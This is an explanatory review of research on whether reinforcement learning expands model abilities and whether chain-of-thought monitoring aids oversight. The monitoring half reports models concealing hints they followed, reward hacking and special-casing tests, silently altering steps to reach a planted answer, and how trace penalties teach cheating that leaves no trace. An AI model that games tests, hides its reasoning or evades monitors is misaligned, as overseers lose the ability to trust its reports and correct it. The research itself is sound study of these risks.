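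## Can reinforcement learning make a model solve problems its base model could not?

In the token-borrowing experiments, reinforcement learning nearly doubled the model's accuracy on single attempts at the AIME problems, but with 256 attempts per problem the base model did just as well. Some researchers conclude from results like this that reinforcement learning only makes a model use its existing abilities more reliably. Others have found problems that a model solves after training but almost never solved before. The two groups disagree partly about what "could not" means for a model whose answers vary between attempts.

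### What 256 attempts can show

If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

| Chance per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 256 attempts | Attempts needed for an even chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 92% | 69 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.5% | about 6,900 |
| 1 in a million | 0.03% | about 693,000 |

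A language model gives almost every possible text some probability above zero, so in a trivial sense every correct solution is "already in the base model". If the model produces a correct solution once in 100 attempts, it has a usable skill, because anyone with a program to check answers can find that solution quickly, but a solution with a probability of 1 in a million would in practice never be seen.

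Reinforcement learning needs at least one success to reward, so it is limited by how often the model already solves a problem. If each attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of success, a group of 16 attempts will include at least one success about 15% of the time. If the chance is 1 in a million, only about one group in 62,500 will include a success.

A benchmark's pass@k is an average over problems, so the model that scores higher at small *k* can score lower at large *k*. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems on a single attempt, and training raises that chance to 90% on the first problem but lowers it to zero on the second. The trained model's pass@1 is 45%, compared with 5% for the base model. But its pass@k can never exceed 50%, while the base model's exceeds 50% at *k* = 14 and approaches 100% as *k* grows.

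### The case for elicitation

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this crossing in real models. For mathematics, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 base models of 7, 14 and 32 billion weights with versions that other groups had trained directly by RLVR, without first training them on worked examples. The six benchmarks ranged from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, to AIME 2024. Both versions of each model received the same prompt, without sample solutions, and could write up to 16,384 tokens.

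The trained models did better with few attempts per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, the 32-billion-weight base model was ahead by about 9% at 128 attempts. Two other trained models, chosen for their strength on AIME, led by nearly 30% at first, but their base models overtook them too. During training, one model's pass@1 rose while its pass@256 fell.

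Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model already contains the trained model's solutions and limits what the trained model can do. They also report that the base model assigns reasonable probability to the reasoning the trained model writes. Six different training algorithms gave similar results, and all of them left single-attempt accuracy far below the base model's pass@256. On this account, reinforcement learning does not bring out everything the base model can do. Distillation, by contrast, could extend the range of problems a model solved, which fits Venhoff and colleagues' finding that imitation teaches new kinds of reasoning step.

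The researchers accept that even random tokens would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts, but they base their argument on the base models succeeding within 128 to 1,024 attempts. This is good evidence about abilities that succeed in roughly 1 in 100 attempts, and it also shows that training made some solutions rarer. It is weaker evidence for a general limit. The base model with borrowed tokens solved more AIME problems in 256 attempts than the trained model did, so a model's weights can help solve more problems than its own pass@256 indicates.

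### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A model given many attempts can also guess the right answer. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so uniform random guessing would produce the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. A base model's guesses are better than uniform because it can often narrow down the answer without properly solving the problem.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore use a measure called CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct. They used another language model, with eight billion weights, to judge the reasoning, and checked some of its verdicts by hand. They applied the measure to Qwen2.5-32B and its RLVR-trained version, DAPO-Qwen-32B, one of the pairs for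 which Yue and colleagues had found that the base model overtook the trained one as the number of attempts grew. Under the new measure, the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

They also explain why a reward for answers alone should improve reasoning. Let *c* be the chance that the model's reasoning on a problem is correct. Correct reasoning leads to the right answer with probability α, and faulty reasoning does so with the smaller probability β. GRPO scores each attempt by how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, divided by the standard deviation σ. In a large group, the expected scores are

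(1 − *c*)(α − β)/σ for correct reasoning, and

−*c*(α − β)/σ for faulty reasoning.

With *c* = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, these are about +1.46 and −0.36. Training thus makes correct reasoning more likely on average, even though some faulty attempts earn the reward.

The theorem assumes that the group contains both successes and failures. If *c* is so small that correct reasoning never appears, training has nothing to strengthen. So the theorem explains how reasoning that already occurs becomes more common, but the argument that reinforcement learning widens the range of problems a model can solve depends on the measurements.

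Yue and colleagues had anticipated the problem of guessing, so they read some solutions themselves. Among the hardest GSM8K questions that the base model answered correctly at all, 24 out of 25 had at least one successful attempt with correct reasoning. For the trained model, the figure was 23 out of 25. On the hardest AIME problems, it was five out of six for the base model, excluding one ambiguous case, and four out of six for the trained model. Guessing therefore seems to be a minor problem, but the AIME sample is tiny, and guessing should matter most on AIME. The automatic judge in the other study covers far more text, though it may give trained models higher scores for their tidier style.

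Programming provides clearer evidence, because a program that passes every hidden test is very unlikely to be a lucky guess. Yue and colleagues found the crossing there as well. However, their programming experiments started from models already trained on instructions or another model's traces, so the results show what reinforcement learning adds to such models, not to a true base model. Wen and colleagues cite another group whose trained model kept its lead on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench with up to 1,024 attempts.

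### Does longer training help?

Another objection is that the experiments stopped too soon. According to Wen and colleagues, *ProRL* (Liu et al., 2025) argued that earlier work had trained models in a single domain, such as mathematics, and for too few steps for real exploration to begin. It reported new patterns of reasoning after training, but acknowledged a loss of capacity as measured by pass@k.

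Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, examined a model's activations over short and long training. They used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that separates activations into features. Researchers usually train a separate autoencoder for each model, so the features of one have no fixed relation to those of another. Du and colleagues instead trained one autoencoder on activations from the starting model and all its later checkpoints, which let them follow the same feature throughout training.

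About ten features accounted for most of the change in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and the change was largest in the late layers. The features that grew stronger responded to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks, the start of new steps and the marks around formulas. Those that weakened responded to the objects and units in the problem, or to connecting phrases. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps.

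These features mostly affect how the model presents its answer. In one example, the starting model correctly worked out that the answer was 7 but left out the tags that the reward program looks for. The trained model did the same arithmetic and added them. The researchers therefore measured accuracy twice, once with the tags required and once without:

| Model | Correct and tagged | Correct, tagged or not |
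| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 5.0% | 27.5% |
| Starting model with the strengthened features added | 19.2% | 33.3% |
| After short reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% |

Most of the apparent gain from short training came from the model learning to use the required tags. When the researchers continued for another 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, accuracy without the tag requirement rose from about 30% to 41%, which they call a modest but genuine improvement in reasoning. However, they measured accuracy on single attempts and do not report whether the starting model could have solved the additional problems with more tries. The result supports the view that short experiments underestimate reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show that long training lets a model solve problems its base model could not.

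They did run that check on another model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They found 29 GSM8K problems that the model got right after reinforcement learning but that the base model had gotten wrong when it always chose its most likely token. They then sampled the base model 64 times on each problem. It solved 60% of them within four attempts, 91% within 16 and all 29 within 64.

None of those solutions was rare. The base model already succeeded on an average of 23.5% of single sampled attempts, so it could clearly already use the skills these problems require. They are also grade-school problems. In a related comparison, putting a few solved examples in the prompt raised a base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% it reached with reinforcement learning. On the harder MATH-500, the examples raised accuracy from 36.0% to 45.2%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 61.4%.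 Simple elicitation thus accounts for nearly all of the gain from reinforcement learning on GSM8K and about a third of it on MATH-500.

Another result suggests that training changes more than format. Du and colleagues found a small set of features that are active during arithmetic. Removing them from the trained model lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing formatting features had little effect. But forcing the arithmetic features to be active in the base model recovered only about 6 points of the 34-point gain from training. These features stayed active as the trained model wrote but faded in the base model. The base model seems to have the parts of the computation but not the ability to sustain it, which resembles the distinction between having a reasoning step and using it at the right time.

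### The edge of competence

When a base model is trained on commercial-scale data, nobody knows exactly what that data contains. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by creating all the data themselves. They trained models with only 100 million weights on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems. Each problem describes a network of quantities that depend on one another, using a story about, say, animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. They measured a problem's difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations it requires.

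A program checked every step of a solution against the correct network. An attempt counted only if all the steps and the answer were right, so guessing the right answer was not enough.

Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. The base model could sometimes solve problems with 11 to 14 operations within 128 attempts, but almost never solved those with 15 to 20. The researchers then ran the same reinforcement learning on four ranges of difficulty: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 and 17–20 operations.

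On problems like those in pretraining, every version of the training raised pass@1 but not pass@128, which matches what Yue and colleagues found. On longer problems, training on problems with 11 to 14 operations consistently raised pass@128, by up to 42%. It did so even on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which were longer than any in that training.

Zhang and colleagues draw two conditions from this. Reinforcement learning produces a real gain at pass@128 only if

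- pretraining has not already covered the task heavily, so that there is room to improve, and
- the training problems lie at the model's "edge of competence", where it usually fails but sometimes succeeds.

If the training problems are too easy, the model learns to do reliably what it could already do, and if they are too hard, it never earns a reward. The researchers suggest choosing problems that the model fails on one attempt but solves in several, and updating the selection as the model improves.

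A model can improve at pass@128 without learning a new method. If it gets each operation right 70% of the time, independently of the others, it solves a 10-step problem in 2.8% of attempts and has a 97% chance of solving it within 128. It solves a 20-step problem in only 0.08% of attempts, and has about a 10% chance within 128. If training raises its reliability to 90% per operation, it solves the 20-step problem in 12% of attempts and almost certainly within 128. The model can now solve a problem it practically could not before, using operations it already knew. Whether that counts as a new ability or a more reliable use of an old one is partly a choice of words, and the end result matters more to someone predicting what a trained model can do.

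The base model did need some exposure to a setting before reinforcement learning could extend its skills there. In another experiment, the researchers varied how often pretraining included simple problems set in a second kind of story. Reinforcement learning could extend the model's skills to that setting, even for problems with 20 operations, when these simple problems made up 1% of the data, but not when they were absent or made up 0.1%. With the same total computation, an extra stage of pretraining on borderline problems followed by reinforcement learning did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than reinforcement learning alone.

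### Reinforcement learning before imitation

The usual order of training may cause some of the narrowing. Developers often train a model on worked solutions (supervised fine-tuning) before reinforcement learning. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model with one billion weights on 50 billion tokens and saved copies along the way. They then trained each copy in several ways, including reinforcement learning alone and fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

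Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to 18% in a model pretrained on only four billion tokens, although some runs from checkpoints this early did not improve. Reinforcement learning alone raised both pass@1 and pass@32, but when it followed fine-tuning, pass@1 rose and pass@32 fell. Bansal and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning restricts the variety of a model's attempts, and that the narrowing reported elsewhere results from the usual practice of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning.

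This doesn't fully explain the results of Yue and colleagues, whose mathematics models also went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. One possible explanation is that Qwen's pretraining data already included many worked solutions, as Olmo's included reasoning traces. Another is that Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, and many of the crossings occur only with more.

Their gains also depended on the problems. On the harder MATH benchmark, reinforcement learning alone was less effective than fine-tuning. A model with four times as many weights performed better at the start but did not gain more. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical text to pretraining increased the gain substantially, which agrees with the finding that reinforcement learning depends on what the model has already learned.

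### New skills from old ones

A model might also gain an ability by combining skills it has only used separately. Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained models on individual functions, *f* and *g*, and withheld the combination *f*(*g*(*x*)). The models then learned to combine the functions through reinforcement learning, and the skill carried over to new settings.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, used a similar task with two operations on five-digit strings. *F* moves the first digit to the end. *G* adds three to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum. Starting from 58213, *F* gives 82135, and *G* then gives 12135. Applying *G* first and then *F* gives 82138. Each test problem required two to four operations, including both *F* and *G*.

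Qu first trained three small models, with 1 to 1.7 billion weights, until they carried out each operation alone almost perfectly. Qu also trained some copies on 100 or 300 examples that combined the operations. The table shows pass@64 on new problems, before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded only fully correct solutions.

| Model | No combined examples | 100 examples | 300 examples |
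| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 18.0% → 48.2% | 89.3% → 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% → 50.0% | 63.3% → 99.1% | 98.7% → 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% → 0% | 7.3% → 32.2% | 53.3% → 97.1% |

Without combined examples, the two Qwen models learned nothing, even though they knew both operations. Gemma went from solving none of the test problems to solving half of them. Its training records show the reason: before training, it had already solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts at each. If it solved each of those six only once, it succeeded about once in 21,000 attempts, which was enough for reinforcement learning to build on.

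Gemma gained a new ability as measured by pass@64 on the test problems, but judged by its training attempts, it already had the ability at a level too low for any ordinary evaluation to detect. The two descriptions are compatible, and the practical question is whether a success is likely enough to occur during training.

Qu therefore proposes replacing the general question with two measurements: how often the base model produces a complete solution, and how well it performs each part alone. If both are high, reinforcement learning amplifies what the model can already do. If the model has the parts but rarely produces a complete solution, it may learn to combine them, provided that it can reach a reward. If it lacks a part, it probably needs other training first. The experiment supports the first measurement better than the second. Some copies that failed at *G* alone could still use it in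 a combination, and reinforcement learning improved them, so testing the parts separately can miss a skill.

Other results on combining skills are mostly less favourable than Yuan's. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models separately on each skill in a pair of mathematical skills. The models often got more than 69% right on each skill, but in almost all cases failed when a problem needed both. On problems that called for a different strategy, accuracy stayed near zero. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five problems if the model had first seen worked chains of two. Without those examples it did not help, even though the model could solve each problem alone. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training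 on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, while training on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

### A theorem about learning to backtrack

The experiments measure whether a model can find an answer at all. A model can also gain by finding it much faster, and *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (Wei and Kim, 2026) gives a mathematical result about this for backtracking. It represents reasoning as a walk through a graph. From the start, a path leads to a fork with *W* branches, one of which ends at the target. Each branch contains *K* obstacles in a row. An obstacle is a pair of points joined by *L* parallel edges, and a single edge leads to the next pair. A walker who reaches the end of a wrong branch has to go all the way back to the fork.

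The model is a simple table. It gives the probability of each next move from the current edge and direction of travel, and the prompt has no influence on its moves. After pretraining, it knows the graph and chooses equally among all the edges at each point. Wei and Kim then compare two kinds of further training:

- Supervised fine-tuning uses only the shortest paths to a target. These paths never go backwards, so the model learns to go forwards, and its behaviour on the way back remains as it was.
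- RLVR uses the model's own walks, with a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for each move. Some of these walks enter wrong branches, and the penalty makes a quick return worthwhile. The model learns to keep going forwards on the way in and backwards on the way out.

With *L* = 5, the fine-tuned model has trouble getting out of a wrong branch. On its way back, it crosses the next obstacle with probability 5/6. It then faces one edge that leads back and five that lead forwards, so it continues back with probability 1/6, which makes its chance of clearing the obstacle 5/36. A single wrong choice sends it forwards, and because it has learned never to turn round when going that way, it walks to the dead end and starts again. It gets out on about one try in 373 with three obstacles and about one in 7 trillion with 15.

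By the theorem, the average number of moves needed is proportional to *WK* for the RLVR-trained model and to *WL*<sup>*K*</sup> for the fine-tuned model. For a fixed *L*, the paper's equations imply that the fine-tuned model's number grows slightly faster than this, by a factor of (*L* + 1)²/*L* per obstacle instead of *L*, so the gap is even larger. In a simulation with 15 branches, 15 obstacles and *L* = 5, the RLVR-trained model's move count settled at about 900.

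The proof relies on strong assumptions. Pretraining must have captured the graph exactly, and training must run to completion under an idealised update rule that uses only the direction of each change. The model in the proof is a table of moves, which is far simpler than a transformer. Most importantly, the fine-tuning data contain no mistakes. Wei and Kim prove that fine-tuning gives the same efficiency as RLVR when it uses the RLVR-trained model's own walks, which include its returns from dead ends. The advantage therefore comes from seeing dead ends, as it did when Gandhi and colleagues trained models on search texts, and reinforcement learning is one way to obtain examples of them.

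Most of the gap also closes if outside software records visited edges and prevents the walker from taking the same edge twice in the same direction. The fine-tuned model then needs only about *L* times as many moves as the other model.

Every model would eventually reach the target in this simulated graph, including the one fresh from pretraining. Reinforcement learning therefore makes no new target reachable, but it does shorten the search. The pretrained model moves at random and would need roughly 50,000 moves on average. RLVR reduces that to about 900, while fine-tuning on shortest paths raises it to many trillions. If a trace could hold only a few thousand moves, the pretrained model would usually fail and the RLVR-trained model would nearly always succeed.

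### Where the findings conflict

Several of the opposing results come from different tasks. Yue and colleagues mostly tested kinds of mathematics that pretraining covers well, and the 29 GSM8K problems were easy for the base model. The clearest gains appear on artificial problems just beyond what the base model can solve. Zhang and colleagues found both patterns in the same small models by changing only the difficulty, so the two sets of findings do not contradict each other.

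The disagreement between Yue and colleagues and Wen and colleagues is more direct, because it concerns the same pair of models. It depends on how many of the base model's right answers come from sound reasoning, and people with enough mathematical training could settle it by reading a large sample. The results on combining skills also conflict, and *Select and Improve* describes its findings as in tension with those of Yuan and colleagues. Qu's explanation is that success depends on whether a complete solution ever appears during training. This fits the difference between Gemma and the two Qwen models, but nobody has tested it on the other experiments.

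The size of the models limits all of these conclusions. The most controlled experiments used models with 100 million to 4 billion weights, and the largest comparisons used models with 32 billion. Wen and colleagues attribute the limited sizes to the cost of reinforcement learning. None of the experiments described here compares a leading company's current base model with the reasoning model made from it. Wen and colleagues also trace the first observation of the pass@k pattern to the 2024 work in which DeepSeek's researchers introduced GRPO.

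Scale could change the answer in either direction. A larger base model solves more problems at least occasionally, which leaves fewer for reinforcement learning to make newly solvable but gives it more successes to reward. Longer training on progressively harder problems could also extend the model's abilities step by step. After enough steps, the model might solve problems that its base model had at most a one-in-a-million chance of solving, even though each step only strengthened something the previous version could already do occasionally.

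## Does search in text make a model easier to oversee?

RLVR rewards right answers, whether or not anyone can follow the reasoning behind them. But the reasoning traces are mostly in ordinary language, and researchers have begun to use them for oversight. In chain-of-thought monitoring, an automated system, usually another language model, reads a model's trace and flags suspicious passages so that software can block an action or a person can investigate.

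### Why some reasoning has to be written

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give the main argument for expecting this to work. It rests on three premises:

- Long enough chains of dependent steps have to pass through the trace.
- The most severe harms, such as a model secretly copying its own weights to another computer, probably require long planning.
- Language models learn in pretraining to use words much as people do, so people can usually understand what they write.

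If all three hold, a monitor that reads the trace will see at least some of the reasoning behind the most dangerous actions.

The theorems about serial depth support the premise about dependent steps, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues developed their measure of opaque serial depth to make that premise precise. Sheffield and colleagues argue that developers should report this depth alongside direct tests of monitoring, since developers can calculate it from a model's design and planned use before training. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) adds that when filler or a restatement of the question replaces the content of a trained model's trace, the model's accuracy falls to a provable ceiling, which is no better than chance on the most serial tasks.

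Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, show the same limit in small models. They trained models with 124 million weights on artificial word problems, where a program can check every step of a trace. Some of the models learned from traces that belonged to other problems. Like the maze models, these did well on average, correctly answering 82% of problems of familiar length, but their accuracy fell as the problems got longer. They solved nearly all problems with up to four operations, but only 30% of those with eleven and 20% of those with fifteen, where always answering zero would score about 15%. Models trained on correct traces solved 98.8% of the longest problems.

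The same experiments show that a trace can be useful without being a valid argument. When the researchers shuffled a tenth of the tokens in the training traces, accuracy barely changed, but none of the resulting traces passed the checks. The checks are strict, and most of the information remained in the text, so a person might have followed some of it. Even models trained only on correct traces became less reliable on problems longer than those in training. On the hardest ones, 31.6% of their correct answers came with invalid traces.

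Korbak and colleagues accept that their argument has gaps, because a trace can contain harmless-looking reasoning while the incriminating part stays in the activations, and some harmful actions may need little reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) disputes, as its title indicates, that a model's need for written reasoning is enough to make monitoring work.

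### Necessity and habit

A model may also write out reasoning that it could have done silently. Korbak and colleagues call this a propensity to think out loud, as opposed to a necessity. Models that exploit flaws in their tests often write about it openly, in phrases such as "Let's hack". RLVR doesn't score the trace, so a model can write things there that its developers have trained it to keep out of its answers. It is unclear how many of the known cases come from necessity rather than propensity. The difference matters because training can remove a propensity far more easily than a need for intermediate results.

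Emmons and colleagues (2025), in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, tested whether Google's Gemini models are easier to monitor when they need to write out their reasoning. They added hints, which could be wrong, to graduate-level science questions. A simple hint states an answer, while a complex one requires the model to calculate it. For example, a complex hint might number the letters from A = 0 and give the answer as (X + D) mod 4, the remainder when X + D is divided by 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, the remainder is 2 and the hint points to C. The models often followed simple hints without mentioning them. They chose the answer in a complex hint hardly more often than they did with no hint, and when they followed one, they wrote out the calculation.

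In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (2026), Arav Dhoot repeated the experiment on eleven models from six families. For each model he used 60 questions that it had answered correctly at least twice in four attempts. The rate at which models silently followed simple hints was 3 percentage points above the no-hint baseline for GPT-OSS-120B and 38 points above it for GPT-5.5, with the other models in between. For complex hints, the largest gap was 5 points.

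The models may have ignored complex hints because they couldn't work them out silently. They may also have become less willing to use a planted answer once they had to reason about it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Dhoot then measured how much each model needed its trace to work out a hint, by comparing its accuracy with a trace to its accuracy when it had to answer immediately. Most models needed a trace to multiply large numbers and find the remainder, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. Some of these hints have a shortcut, and a model that learns it no longer needs a trace. For example, to find (381 × 350) mod 4, a model can skip the long multiplication and multiply the remainders of 381 and 350 after division by 4, which are 1 and 2, to get 2.

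Even when models could work out a hint silently, they usually mentioned it. For every combination of model and task, at most 30% of the answers that followed a hint concealed it, and this share had little relation to how much the model needed its trace. Much of the openness in these tests therefore seems to be habit, and Dhoot warns that it could disappear if developers trained models against monitors.

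*Necessity protects chain of thought monitoring by prevention*, a five-week course project, points to another limit. Misleading suggestions changed at most 2.2% of three small models' answers to grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 4% to 41% on questions of recall and common sense. Too few mathematics answers changed to test whether the traces disclosed the suggestions, so the result doesn't show that the traces were honest. The need to calculate may have protected the answers, but the protection may equally have come from the models' ability to check a suggested number by calculating.

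### What a written search leaves out

A trace may reveal much more about a search's candidates than about how the model evaluates them.

Suppose a programming agent has to make a failing test pass. Its trace lists three options: repairing the function, adding a special case for the test's input, or asking the user what the function should do. The agent rejects the repair as too long and adds the special case. A monitor reading the trace can see that the agent considered the repair and decided against it. Without the trace, the monitor would have only the finished code, where the special case might look like an innocent mistake.

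The agent's reason for the choice is less certain. The repair may really have been too long, or the agent may have learned that special cases earn reward and written a plausible excuse. The trace also omits any option that the network assigned too low a probability to write down.

In a follow-up study of the open model Olmo-3, Dhoot found reasoning traces that showed the model's calculation but not the aim that guided it. Each question came with a wrong answer in its metadata. At one stage of training, in an estimated 42% of cases, the model changed a constant, dropped a minus sign or altered a step without saying so, until the calculation produced that wrong answer.

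Researchers can sometimes recover the criterion behind choices by comparing many of them, as Chen and colleagues did for four-in-a-row. For the programming agent, they could vary the length of the repair. If the agent still added a special case when the repair took only one line, length was not the reason.

Many companies release summaries in place of full traces, and these can hide more of the search. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that summarising can remove hedging, backtracking and self-correction. A reader would then see the chosen line of reasoning without the rejected ones.

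### Reading text or analysing circuits

The alternative is to look for the search in the activations, as researchers did with chess and Sokoban. Nobody seems to have tried both methods on the same search, so any comparison has to draw on separate studies.

Reading a reasoning trace takes much less effort than analyzing search inside a model's weights. A general language model can read traces for almost any task, though longer traces take more compute. The Sokoban analysis required methods designed for one small network. Korbak and colleagues expect that turning such methods into reliable tools for overseeing language-model agents will take further research breakthroughs.

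Circuit analysis can reveal parts of a search that a model doesn't write down, including how it chooses between options. In a network that plays Sokoban, circuit analysis showed that the network chooses between routes by the strength of their activations, though its moves alone would suggest that it was looking for the shortest path. But circuit analysis covers only the mechanisms that researchers find, and Anthropic's tools may have missed some of the rhymes that Claude planned.

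Circuit analysis includes interventions, so it also gives better evidence of cause than reading a trace does. A negative result is weak evidence with either method, because a harmful search may leave no suspicious text and may also go undetected in the activations.

Reading the model's written reasoning is more practical for everyday oversight, while circuit analysis is better suited to checking important cases. This approach depends on the model continuing to write out a useful part of its search.

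### Measuring what a monitor can predict

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a summary of the paper *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan and colleagues, defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. The property can be misconduct, such as cheating on a test, or something neutral, such as which theorem the model used. The researchers built 13 evaluations of three kinds:

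- Intervention evaluations change something in the model's situation, for example by adding a hint. The monitor has to find evidence in the trace of why the model's behaviour changed.
- Process evaluations use problems with few possible solution paths, which experts list in advance. The monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- Outcome-property evaluations use a property that the researchers can measure independently, such as whether a program exploits a flaw in its tests. The monitor has to predict it from the model's reasoning or actions.

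Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, explain the score that both studies use:

g-mean² = (true positive rate) × (true negative rate).

A monitor that catches 90% of cheating and clears 80% of honest runs scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero because it clears no honest runs. One that flags half of all runs at random scores 0.25.

A monitor's usefulness in practice depends on how common cheating is, which its score doesn't reflect. If one run in 1,000 involves cheating, the monitor with a score of 0.72 will raise about 200 false alarms for every case it could catch. That may still be acceptable when responding to an alarm takes little effort, as in Korbak and colleagues' example of having the model try again.

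OpenAI found that in almost every setting, a monitor that could read the trace did substantially better than one that saw only actions and final outputs. Giving the monitor more time to reason also helped more when it could read the trace. The main exception to the generally good results was a test of whether models adjust moral judgements to please a user, where monitorability was very low. This may be because agreeing with someone requires little calculation.

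Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. To test how model size affects this, OpenAI pretrained a series of models using amounts of computation that varied by a factor of 100, then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same problems. A smaller model that thinks for a long time can come close to the ability of a larger one that thinks briefly, and its reasoning is easier to monitor. The larger model does more computation for each token, so it can keep more of its reasoning in its activations.

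The smaller model requires more computation at run time and may be slightly less capable. OpenAI calls these drawbacks a monitorability tax. The size of the tax is uncertain because the researchers trained each model only once, tested capability only in mathematics, science and programming, and ignored how long users would have to wait. The newest OpenAI model in the wider study is GPT-5 Thinking, so the study's results may not hold for later models.

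### How training changes monitorability

OpenAI also tracked monitorability during two of its large reinforcement learning runs. It rose early in training and then changed little. This is encouraging, but two runs can't show what happens with much more training.

Xiong and colleagues found that the improvement depends on the training data. They trained two small models that could already write long traces on mathematics, programming, science, instruction following or mixtures of these. On average, scores rose by 0.06 to 0.17 in the first 300 steps, then changed by between −0.04 and +0.09 over the next 500. Instruction-following tasks, which require a model to satisfy stated constraints, helped most consistently. Adding a final stage of these tasks raised Qwen3-4B's best score from 0.542 to 0.639.

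More capable models were not reliably more monitorable. Allowing longer traces during training made one model slightly more capable but lowered its average monitorability from 0.36 to 0.29. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding that longer thinking helps, because that finding concerns the length of reasoning when the model is in use. But the result shows that extra text can also be repetitive or diffuse.

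Scores were also lower on harder test questions, which seems to conflict with the necessity argument. This may be because Emmons and colleagues made the hint hard to use, not the question, so a model had to write in order to follow it. When the question is hard but the hint is easy, a model has more reason to follow the hint and no need to write about it. A hard question puts reasoning into the trace only if the model solves it by reasoning. Xiong and colleagues similarly suspect that the models relied on hints when a question was beyond their ability.

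Xiong and colleagues' analysis of attention gives a reason to doubt the monitorability score. Monitorability rose when the trace and answer attended more to the prompt, and tended to fall when the answer attended more to the trace. Since the hints are in the prompt, a model could score well by mentioning them even if its trace had little influence on the answer. The researchers therefore changed the conclusions of traces and checked whether the answers changed too. The results agreed closely with the monitorability score for Qwen3-4B on most tasks, but less consistently for the smaller model.

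Other stages of training can also affect disclosure. In Dhoot's study of Olmo-3, after training on worked examples, the model concealed 43% of the hints it followed. That share rose to more than half after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. RLVR then made the model follow hints less often without clearly changing how often it concealed them. These results come from one family of models, and other training recipes may produce different results.

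Baker and colleagues (2025) warn in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that penalising a model whenever its trace contains bad intentions can teach it to hide the intentions and continue the behaviour.

Penalizing a model for mentioning cheating in its reasoning can train it to cheat without mentioning it. Suppose an honest repair passes a program's tests 30% of the time and cheating passes them 90% of the time. Passing earns one point, and a monitor deducts one point if the trace mentions cheating. On average, honest work earns 0.3 points, open cheating loses 0.1 and cheating without mentioning it earns 0.9. If the model ever tries silent cheating, training will strengthen it, and the cheating will continue without appearing in the trace.

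Weaker pressures may have similar effects. Korbak and colleagues mention penalties for long traces. They also mention training final answers to look good, which can change the trace because the same weights produce the answer and the trace. Developers who use a monitor to find and repair flaws in their training tasks may also, over many runs, select for models whose cheating the monitor misses. Korbak and colleagues don't rule out all training on traces, because some of it might make models reason more safely. They want developers to measure how much such training reduces monitorability before deciding whether to use it.

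### Why faithfulness and monitorability need separate evidence

A trace is faithful if it reflects the computation behind the answer. Its monitorability also depends on what the monitor is looking for and how well the monitor can judge the text. Li and colleagues argue that researchers therefore need separate evidence for faithfulness and monitorability, and give two case studies.

In one experiment, a DeepSeek model with 14 billion weights looked for security flaws in code. The researchers found a direction in its activations associated with identifying a flaw. Removing that direction changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing random directions changed it in 5 to 11. This is modest evidence that the model's written reasoning is connected to its computation.

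Three OpenAI models then judged the analyses. They received the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer, and labeled each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. Their majority verdict was right 42% of the time, while always choosing "correct" would have been right 53% of the time. In one case, the DeepSeek model claimed that hidden null characters would make a program reserve too little memory before copying text. The functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character, so the error could not occur. The judges all accepted the claim, but human experts rejected it. The judges failed as monitors because they couldn't assess the argument, and a more faithful trace would not have helped.

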